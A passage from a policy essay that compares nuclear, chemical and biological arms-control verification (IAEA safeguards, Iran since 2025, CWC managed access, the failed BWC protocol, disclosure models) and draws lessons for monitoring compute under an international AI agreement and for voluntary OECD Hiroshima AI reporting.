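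The IAEA needed a new agreement to get wider access. The Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997, requires states that adopt it to declare uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, exports of specialized equipment, and every building on a nuclear site, as well as nuclear material. They must also report research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can usually visit a location on 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice.

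The protocol requires a state to report fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorizes or controls. For certain sensitive research that private companies do on their own, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out about it. This exception matters little when governments control most of the work, but a similar one would make an AI declaration much less useful, because private companies do most frontier AI research.

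Adopting the protocol is voluntary, even for NPT members that accept ordinary safeguards. In a state that has not adopted it, the IAEA may have the right to search for undeclared activity but lack the best tools for doing so.

### How the IAEA judges a whole state

Until the 1990s, the IAEA mainly checked whether each declared plant could account for its nuclear material. It now also checks whether the information about a country makes sense as a whole. Its analysts work out the technically plausible ways the country could obtain one significant quantity, without judging whether its leaders want a weapon. For example, the country might take spent fuel from a declared reactor, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at a hidden site.

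The analysts then work out what evidence each step would leave. Taking the fuel might break a seal or appear on camera. Extracting the plutonium would take special equipment and leave chemical and radioactive traces. If the country has no extraction plant, the analysts would look for signs of construction and relevant imports. They compare their findings with the country's declarations and ask for an explanation or access if the two don't match. An AI monitor could do something similar for a run of 10²⁷ operations, which B might carry out on undeclared chips, across many small sites or in rented data centers abroad.

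For a state with both an ordinary safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. It does so when it has found no sign that the state diverted declared material, misused a declared plant or had undeclared material or activities anywhere, and considers its search good enough. Because the IAEA can search only in the places and ways open to it, the conclusion doesn't prove that nothing is hidden.

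The broader conclusion also allows the IAEA to reduce routine checks at some of the state's plants, because diverted material is of little use for weapons without somewhere to process it. Governments also value the prestige of receiving it. The United Arab Emirates received the conclusion for a fourth year, according to the newspaper article *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026), which calls it the IAEA's highest assurance.

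Under this approach, known as the state-level concept, two countries with similar plants may receive different numbers of inspections. Russia and several other states, including Iran, objected strongly in the early 2010s. They feared that IAEA staff would treat friendly countries leniently and rely on intelligence from Western governments to justify inspecting others more often. They also argued that member states had never agreed to let IAEA staff replace fixed rules with their own judgment.

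The IAEA gave its board longer explanations in 2013 and 2014. It said that the approach gave it no new rights and placed no new duties on states. It also limited itself to six factors when it adapts its work to a country:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion about the state
- the state's nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the ability of its national authority
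- which inspection methods the IAEA can use there
- how well the state cooperates
- the IAEA's past experience in the state

The list excludes alliances and forms of government, and the IAEA describes the factors as objective. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody still has to judge how well a state has cooperated. But if equal plants got equal inspections, inspectors would spend most of their time in countries with large civilian industries, even if they already understood those industries thoroughly, and would have less time for a country with few declared plants and many unanswered questions. A fixed schedule is also easier for a cheater to plan around.

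The same dispute would probably arise in an AI agreement. If a monitor visited country B's data centers twice as often as country A's, B would want to know why, and would not be satisfied to hear only that the monitor's analysts were more worried about it. It would help to publish the factors that determine how often the monitor visits, and to give countries the right to see and respond to the reasons for extra visits.

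### Results and cost

Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report, gives figures from the IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2025, which covers 190 states. Inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 sites, and the IAEA reached a conclusion of some kind for 179 states.

| Agreements in force | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
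| Full safeguards and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards with an outdated protocol for small quantities | 11 | None |
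| Safeguards on particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | The items remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary safeguards in the five recognized nuclear powers | 5 | Material in selected plants remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

The remaining state is Iran, which the statement discusses separately.

Only 75 of the 190 states received the broader conclusion, even though the protocol is almost 30 years old. The total was the same in 2024, when, according to the IAEA, Morocco received it for the first time. For another 95 states, the IAEA concluded only that their declarations were correct, not that they were complete.

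The 11 states without a conclusion have little or no nuclear material. Under an old version of their agreements, they have to report little, and the IAEA has limited rights to check. In its 2025 report to member states, the IAEA said it could no longer reach a conclusion about such states, 20 years after its board had approved a better version. Withholding the conclusion gave them a reason to update their agreements, and four states did so during 2025.

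In 2025 the IAEA also checked over 24,000 seals, operated almost 1,400 cameras, took almost 1,000 samples and bought over 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors spent over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reports, an average of almost five days per verification.

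IAEA verification is fairly cheap. Its regular budget was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, far less than the cost of a single large AI data center. That comes to about €50,000 per field verification, including the laboratories, cameras and analysts. But the IAEA depends on governments to pay their contributions, so a state that dislikes being monitored could hinder the agency by paying late, without expelling inspectors. In late 2025, about €135 million was overdue across the whole agency, enough to threaten its operations and payroll, according to the automated news service AllMind.

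### Iran since June 2025

Iran has ordinary safeguards but no Additional Protocol in force. It applied the protocol voluntarily for several years and stopped in 2021. By June 2025, inspectors had found uranium particles at three sites that Iran had never declared, which raised doubts about whether its declarations were complete. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the board that Iran had tried to clean up the sites. The IAEA was also concerned about Iran's stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had declared and inspectors had been measuring.

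On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had failed to meet its safeguards obligations. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. This chronology comes from the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

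By then Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, by the IAEA's estimate. It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities. According to the IAEA's glossary, a state with the necessary plants and tested methods could turn highly enriched uranium compounds into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks. Inspectors therefore need to check such material often, but they have not verified this stockpile since the attacks.

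Inspectors briefly regained some access. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025. By November, Grossi told the board, inspectors had visited many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). They still had no access to the bombed sites. The IAEA also asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for updated descriptions of the damaged plants (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the board passed a resolution demanding detailed information about the stockpile, and Iran announced the same day that the Cairo agreement was over.

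Another attempt failed in early 2026. Iran and the IAEA had planned technical talks in Vienna for the week of 2 March, according to a note by Iran's mission there that appears in ILNA's *اجرای پادمان در ایران تعلیق نشده است*. War broke out again on 28 February, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors once more. The only inspections reported since then were at the Bushehr power plant. Grossi referred to one in June in a speech covered by *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* (2026), and the November report lists another in September. Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, so the IAEA learns almost nothing about the stockpile by inspecting it.

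The board kept increasing the diplomatic pressure on Iran. In June 2026 it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand again that Iran account for the uranium (JNS, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, 2026). In September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. China, Russia and Niger voted against the referral (The Times of Israel, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*). The Council can impose sanctions, but Russia and China can veto them.

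Iran's ambassador replied that air strikes had made inspections "materially impossible" and that Iran had not suspended its obligations. Iran also points out that its safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime. The IAEA answers that the agreement applies in all circumstances. Nobody can expect inspectors to work in a building under attack, but Iran could have sent the IAEA a written account of its uranium without letting anyone in. It may have feared that such an account would help its enemies choose targets. Iran's mission later accused Grossi, in a note reprinted in Mehr News Agency's *ايران*, of making public statements that hostile governments could exploit.

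In the November report, the IAEA said that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The uranium may be under rubble, or Iran may have moved it, and the IAEA cannot tell which. The agency is also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant shortly before the war of June 2025, and inspectors have never seen it.

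Grossi told the board on 18 November 2026 that Iran had still provided no information about the declared material and facilities in question, and he proposed "gradual, technical steps" toward the inspectors' return, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran maintained that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended.

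If inspectors return, they will have to find the uranium, measure it again and explain any difference from their last measurement, after more than a year without reliable seals or cameras. Old questions can sometimes be settled when a government cooperates. In September 2026, Grossi reported that the IAEA had resolved its questions about nuclear work under Syria's fallen Assad government with the new government's help.

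A similar gap would do more lasting damage in an AI agreement. Uranium that inspectors lose track of still exists, and they may find it later. If monitors lost access to B's data centers for a year, they could count the chips when they returned, but the computing time would be gone. B might have used it to train a model that fits on a few disks. A and B would need to agree beforehand which records B must preserve during an interruption and how long A should wait before treating the interruption as a breach.

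They would also have to decide how much the monitor could tell A about where B's chips are. An inventory precise enough to reveal missing chips would also show an attacker where to strike, and after June 2025 B would have reason to consider that risk before providing one.

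## Inspecting private industry: chemical and biological weapons

One risk of accepting monitors is that an inventory could help an enemy choose targets. Private companies also worry that an inspector who checks that a factory isn't making weapons may see how it makes its products. Two treaties have had to deal with this worry, with very different results. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, international inspectors visit about 200 industrial sites a year. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and an attempt to add them failed in 2001.

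### How a chemical firm reports

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into ink, plastic or medicine, so the negotiators of the CWC couldn't simply ban them. The treaty forbids anyone to use toxic chemicals as weapons and sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's central body, explains in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) that a chemical's schedule depends on how useful it is for weapons and how much industry needs it. The inspection figures in the table come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

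| Category | Contents | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents with little or no peaceful use | Sarin | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals useful for weapons that industry makes in modest amounts | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals useful for weapons that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | 10 |
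| Other plants | Large producers of unlisted organic chemicals | A plant making more than 200 tonnes a year | 130 |

Plants in the last category have to report even if they handle no listed chemical, because some of them could switch to making one. An agreement on AI might likewise require large data centers to report, whatever their owners say the centers are used for.

A company reports to its own government, which reports to the OPCW. In Britain, about 350 organizations a year supply figures to an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). By law, companies, universities and individuals must answer the office's questions and admit OPCW inspectors. The office reports each year's activities within 90 days of the year's end. It also reports plans for Schedule 1 chemicals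 at least 90 days before the year begins, and plans for the others at least 60 days before.

The OPCW inspected industrial sites in 39 countries in 2025 and planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Inspectors rarely visit any given plant. In Britain, 66 organizations reported making unlisted organic chemicals on a large scale, and inspectors made three visits to such sites in 2025. At that rate, each organization would get a visit about once every 22 years. Inspectors also choose only from sites that governments have declared, so, like the nuclear inspectors with their 200 containers, they cannot find a secret plant this way.

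Even this modest program depends on governments paying on time. In November 2026, the OPCW's director-general said that about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, had not arrived and that she had asked all divisions to pause operations from 1 December, according to *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) by the Russian state news agency TASS.

### Managed access

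The CWC protects trade secrets through managed access, rules that let a plant limit what inspectors see as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came with. Managers may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may ask inspectors to pick a certain number of rooms at random instead of walking through all of them, and may restrict sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. If a state keeps inspectors out of an area during a challenge inspection, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way.

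To limit what inspectors learn from samples, their instrument can run in a "blinded" mode, in which its software compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches. The inspectors can then learn whether the sample contains a nerve agent without learning anything about the plant's new pesticide.

Confidentiality rules still apply after an inspection ends. The OPCW classifies information by sensitivity, gives staff access only to what they need for their work, and has them sign secrecy agreements. A special commission handles disputes between states and the organization over leaks.

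Chemical manufacturers helped develop these rules and let officials practice inspections at their plants. They did not want to be associated with chemical weapons. They also would have lost customers if their countries had stayed out of the treaty, because its parties may not trade Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals with countries outside it.

### The inspection that nobody requests

The CWC addresses secret plants by letting any party demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, anywhere in another party's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. Yet in October 2025 the OPCW reported that no state had ever requested one. The director-general's statement of March 2026 discusses allegations about Syria, Ukraine and Sudan at length but mentions no request.

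Governments probably have several reasons for not requesting challenge inspections. An accuser has to say where to look and why, which may reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities. The accused state can keep inspectors outside a site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, so it may have time to remove evidence. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused state will claim that they have cleared it. It could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's defense laboratories. Governments also have milder options, such as asking for an explanation through the OPCW. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but after almost 30 years without a request, the first one would look very hostile.

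This suggests that A and B should not rely on inspections that one side must demand of the other. The OPCW carries out routine inspections without anyone having to make an accusation.

### What persistent checking established in Syria

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 to avert airstrikes after a chemical attack near Damascus. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations and more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria declared, but it was never able to verify that the declaration was complete.

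From 2014 on, OPCW experts compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and interviews. They identified 26 problems, of which they had resolved only seven by the end of June 2026. OPCW investigators also found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. As Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the Executive Council inferred from the attacks that Syria had not declared its whole program. When Syria failed to correct the declaration, the parties suspended its voting rights in April 2021.

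The OPCW could therefore show that something was missing long before it could show what it was or where. It learned much more after President Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government opened sites and archives. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, AP (2026) reported. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack, according to UN News' *Syria*. Syria amended its declaration in June, and in August it destroyed 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In early November inspectors identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The OPCW believes that more than 100 other locations may have been involved in the program.

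Inspectors can lose evidence even when a government is willing to cooperate. In August 2025, experts from Assad's program told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo that might count as chemical weapons. The OPCW asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place, and on 10 December it repeated a general request to preserve suspected sites (OPCW, 2026). When inspectors reached the base on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that they were removed on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders, but nobody can now establish for certain what was in all 75. The secretariat told every party about the episode, as a 2013 decision on Syria required.

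In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 states co-sponsored (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026). The original terms required Syria to first complete all the measures demanded of it in 2020, and 19 of the 26 problems were still open. The parties had changed those terms in November 2025 so that they could reward cooperation before the accounts were complete. That was probably sensible, because under the old terms the new government would still have been penalized for its predecessor's lies while it helped to uncover them.

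Better evidence didn't persuade Russia, whose delegate told the UN Security Council after the finds of May 2026 that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself". Britain wants the parties to strengthen the verification system by the CWC's 2028 review conference, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

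### Voluntary returns on biology

The BWC bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has nearly 190 parties, but only a handful of staff in Geneva support it. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange annual returns, known as confidence-building measures, which they expanded in 1991. The forms ask about high-security laboratories, biological defense programs, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories, relevant laws and past weapons programs. Until the early 2020s, fewer than half of the parties sent in a return each year. Fewer than a third let the public read theirs. The convention's staff in Geneva collect and circulate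 the returns but have no mandate to check them.

The returns give governments a list of laboratories and of officials to call, and a state that takes them seriously has to find out what its own institutes are doing. But they are poor at revealing what a government wants to hide. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program after it joined the BWC. When anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and they were still giving that explanation when they sent in their first returns. Russia admitted to the offensive program in its return for 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

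Open societies also leave things out of their self-reports. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same. The United States had not declared the project. Officials considered it defensive and legal, and they may have been right, but a foreign government that discovered it independently would have had trouble telling it from a violation.

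### Why the protocol failed

In 1995 the parties to the BWC began negotiating a protocol to give it a verification system. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. Under this draft, states would have declared biodefense programs and certain industrial sites, an international body would have visited some of these sites at random, and any party could have asked for an investigation of a suspected violation.

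American drug companies opposed the random visits. Their trade association feared that inspectors would learn about production methods and that a visit, or an ambiguous result, would make the public suspect an innocent company. The companies also worried about inspectors taking samples, because anyone who takes a few living cells of a microbe can grow more. A drug made by fermentation depends on a particular strain, which may have taken years to develop. The industry was more willing to accept an investigation after a serious accusation, if governments had to approve it first.

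On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting could not fix it. It argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats, since a weapons laboratory can be small and its staff can clean it quickly. It also argued that the visits would endanger trade secrets and American defenses against biological attack, and it feared that other states would use the protocol to weaken export controls. European governments replied that imperfect checks would still make cheating harder. Supporters also complained that American negotiators had insisted on many of the limits that weakened the draft.

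The parties did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the BWC. The group was due to finish by the end of 2025, but the parties had still not agreed how to verify compliance when 2026 began. Their next review conference is due by 2027. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system, though he gave few details.

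### Enough information to catch cheating, but not too much

The American objections were that inspectors would not see enough to catch cheating and would learn too much about unrelated matters. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) shows how these two problems together can make an agreement impossible.

In the model, A watches B, which may arm. Every year the two divide a benefit worth 1. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the whole stream is worth 10. Each year A either offers B a share or takes a costly step, such as attacking B or building up its own arms. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to arm in secret.

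An agreement has to meet two requirements. The first is transparency, which means that A must be likely enough to catch B that cheating doesn't pay:

d[s + p(1 − s)]S ≥ ds(N − P) − k

Here d is the discount factor, s is the chance that a year of secret arming succeeds, p is the chance that A detects an attempt, and k is what the attempt costs B. S is how much more the two get from the agreement than they would if it broke down. N is what a conflict would be worth to B once B had armed, and P is what B gets if A catches it. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

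Suppose, with made-up figures, that a conflict today would be worth 5 to A and 4 to B, so that avoiding it saves 1. Arming costs B 0.1 and succeeds 20 percent of the time, and a conflict would then be worth 8 to B:

0.9 × [0.2 + 0.8p] × 1 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 4) − 0.1

0.18 + 0.72p ≥ 0.62, so p must be at least about 61 percent

If A's satellites would detect only 30 percent of attempts, B has to let inspectors in.

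The second requirement is security. A must not learn so much from its inspectors that it would rather attack than keep the agreement. Let W be what a conflict is worth to A once B has opened up. The agreement can last only if what the two could get by abandoning it adds up to no more than the 10 available:

1 + 0.9W − 0.1 + 0.9 × [0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4] ≤ 10, so W can be at most about 5.3

The 1 is this year's benefit, 0.9W is the value to A of starting a conflict next year, and the rest is what B could expect if it shut the inspectors out and armed openly. So B can accept inspections that raise W from 5 to at most 5.3. If the visits needed to catch 61 percent of attempts also showed A how to cripple B's power grid, and raised W to 5.5, the two could not agree. Giving A less access would not help, because A would then miss too much cheating. In general, no agreement is possible when deterring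 B from cheating requires more openness than B can safely allow.

Coe and Vaynman find that when inspections reveal nothing except cheating, an agreement is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In their model, A can detect B's arming while it is still under way, and B then gains nothing that it couldn't have had without an agreement. In the earlier example of A and B, a large enough temptation defeated even perfect monitoring because B kept a year's winnings before A could react. Whether an AI agreement resembles their model depends on whether A would learn of a forbidden training run before it finished.

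The model leaves out false alarms, which made cooperation considerably harder in the earlier example, but its historical evidence is suggestive. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies and aircraft, where limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted such inspections because they might have revealed its weaknesses. Policy can also change with the people in charge. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty after a change of leaders or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

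The chemical and biological weapons treaties fit the theory fairly well. Inspectors can use a blinded instrument to confirm that a plant is making no nerve agent without learning what it does make. Biological violations take more access to find, because the work is small in scale and resembles ordinary research, and that access exposes more about legitimate work. The fit is imperfect because the model concerns military secrets, while the drug companies mainly feared competitors. The BWC's parties also had less reason to hurry, because many governments then considered germs poor weapons.

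### Telling a body that can keep a secret

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state, A, learns everything the inspectors see. An international body can ease the trade-off between transparency and security by keeping the details to itself and telling A only the conclusion. Carnegie and Carson argue that such a body is also likely to receive more of the evidence that states would otherwise withhold.

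Some researchers call a state's choice about whether to share evidence of a violation a disclosure dilemma, because publicity can get the violator punished but also helps others avoid detection. The United States published photographs of Soviet missiles during the Cuban missile crisis, and an internal assessment later concluded that the disclosures had damaged its intelligence gathering. In 1978, after that experience, it kept to itself clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons program. States can also withhold evidence to protect companies' secrets. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of subsidizing its aircraft industry, Canada held back much of the evidence that might have cleared it.

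They tested the argument on nuclear cases in a 2019 article, *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They collected data on the intelligence that states had given the IAEA and examined all known cases of suspected proliferation. After the IAEA strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing supports the argument more directly than the drop in suspected facilities. But the IAEA's reforms followed the discovery of Iraq's program and the end of the Cold War, both of which gave governments other reasons to share intelligence and some countries other reasons to give up weapons work.

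Secrecy also creates two problems. States choose what to hand over, so those with the best intelligence services can influence which countries the body investigates. And outsiders can't check a conclusion that rests on secret evidence. The OPCW would find it harder to answer Russia's dismissal of its findings if it could publish nothing. A central AI monitor would need rules on both problems before its first serious case. These should include which findings it must share with every party, as the OPCW had to share the news about the missing cylinders.

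### Where AI fits

Model weights, the numbers that a developer obtains from a training run, are more like the drug companies' microbes than like a chemical, because someone who takes one copy can make more. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can also run the model. An inspector who took a full copy out of B's data center would have most of what the training run produced, and a developer would be at least as reluctant as a drug company to allow that.

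AI's many civilian uses also make agreement harder. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, sort technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and by how deeply the technology is built into both the economy and the armed forces. Agreement is hardest when outsiders can't tell the uses apart and the technology is deeply built into both. AI models meet both conditions. The same model can find a flaw in a hospital's software to repair it or to exploit it, and a monitor reading the logs might not know which.

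Chips are closer to the chemical case, because they are physical objects and a forbidden training run needs thousands of them. An agreement could set reporting thresholds in chips or FLOP, as the CWC sets them in tonnes. B could show inspectors a random selection of its server halls with the screens off, and a trusted instrument could report, without copying the model, whether a job had stayed under the limit. Building an instrument that both A and B would trust is an unsolved problem. Chemists also knew which molecules to look for, while nobody has a comparable list for dangerous AI models.

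An agreement about chips and large training runs could borrow much from the CWC, while one about weights, training methods or the internal use of models would face many of the objections that defeated the BWC protocol. AI's military value makes even the easier agreement harder to reach than the CWC was. By the time the CWC's negotiators finished, the United States and Russia had already agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. If country B's armed forces depend on the models and data centers that country A wants to inspect, a visit could teach A how to improve its own models and where B is vulnerable. B's government would then have reasons to refuse even if its companies were willing.

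## Voluntary reports by AI developers to international bodies

Some AI companies already report to an international body on how they manage the risks of their models, although no treaty requires it. If a state could trust such reports, it could learn something about another state's developers without sending inspectors. Economists have studied when voluntary reports are credible, mostly in cases where sellers know more about their products than buyers do.

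### When silence is bad news

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers may reveal nearly everything about their products without a law requiring it, as long as buyers can check what they say. Suppose five developers have safeguards that score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own score. Customers can check any score a developer publishes, and they pay in proportion to the score they expect.

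If all five stay silent, customers expect the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 40, so the developer with 60 then gains by publishing too. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 also publishes. The developer with 20 gains nothing by publishing, but customers can infer its figure because it is the only one still silent.

Now suppose publishing takes the equivalent of 25 points from a developer, because rivals learn from the details. The developer with 100 still publishes, since a net 75 is better than the average of 60. The four silent developers then average 50, so the developer with 80 also publishes, for a net 55. The remaining three average 40. The developer with 60 would net only 35 by publishing, so it stays silent, and outsiders can't distinguish it from the developer with 20.

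Customers must also notice when a seller withholds information and hold it against the seller. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after American law required nutrition labels. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattiest ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to carry labels, which suggests that many shoppers hadn't realized that a dressing without a label was probably high in fat.

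If nobody can check the scores, the process never starts. A developer whose safeguards score 20 can claim 100 as easily as a developer that really scored 100, so customers should ignore both claims. Economists call such claims cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener want the same thing, as when a developer asks its government for help against hackers. A claim that damages the speaker is also easier to believe, because a liar would probably have said something more flattering.

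### The Hiroshima reports

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its 2023 summit in Japan and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers later that year. It then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor who was following the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In response, the OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions on seven subjects. Those subjects, listed in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), include risk testing, information security, incident management and the labeling of AI-generated content. They do not include computing capacity or the size of training runs, which A most wants to know about.

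An organization must answer every question and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires the secretariat to check that the organization is based in an eligible country, that it has answered everything and that its links work. The secretariat may ask for supporting material, but it does not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organization from its public list for giving false information or acting contrary to its report, but someone else would probably have to discover the problem first. By contrast, examiners in the OECD's peer reviews of governments visit and ask follow-up questions.

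By 30 November 2026, the OECD's website had 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Google took part in the first round (OECD, 2025). A Korean preparatory school also reported twice, and the newcomers in 2026 include the company that runs the Paris metro. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral have not reported, although Mistral was one of more than 50 organizations that pledged in May 2026 to complete the new version of the questionnaire (OECD, 2026). Amazon made the same pledge, but its only report dates from 2025. Fewer than half of the organizations that pledged had a 2026 report on the website by the end of November.

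DeepSeek and Alibaba couldn't have reported, because the Hiroshima reporting framework is open only to organizations in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions. If B also met none of them, A would learn nothing from the Hiroshima reports about developers based in B.

There is little sign that a missing report counts against Meta or xAI, although disclosure theory suggests that it should. When Bogen and colleagues surveyed people who work on AI, about half of the 110 respondents knew of the framework but not its details. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* says that participants in the framework also "strongly object" to any ranking of the reports because they fear it would penalize honesty. A candid company could indeed rank below one that claimed to have no problems,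 but if nobody compares reports, a developer loses little by filing a poor one or none.

The reports also call for some caution because companies have reason to describe their practices favorably. *The HAIP reporting framework*, from the OECD, describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, whose aims included winning regulators' trust and influencing future rules.

### What the reports contain

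The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports was fairly positive. Developers of highly capable models said they had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger technology firms described more advanced ways of evaluating risks. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still uncommon.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, ranging from 9 to 60 pages, and judged most of the answers to be "high-level and difficult to verify." Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models, which made the reports hard to compare. Most reports didn't make clear which measures were already in place and which were only planned. Companies described red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test results. Some developers with plenty of staff to write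 detailed answers instead linked to their own web pages, which they can later change.

Part of the problem was that many questions asked whether an organization did something, so a company could answer yes without explaining what it did. The second version, launched in May 2026, combines tick boxes with written descriptions for several questions. Readers can now count how many organizations report a practice and more easily notice when one doesn't report it.

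The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* covers 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. Of the organizations that submitted them, 26 build or use AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of actions on their own. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 20 of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight said they assess what an agent can reach, such as its tools, data and connected systems, as well as the model itself. These answers are easier to compare than those in the first round, but outsiders still can't check them. The OECD has extended the deadline for reports for its next full analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

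### The Seoul promises

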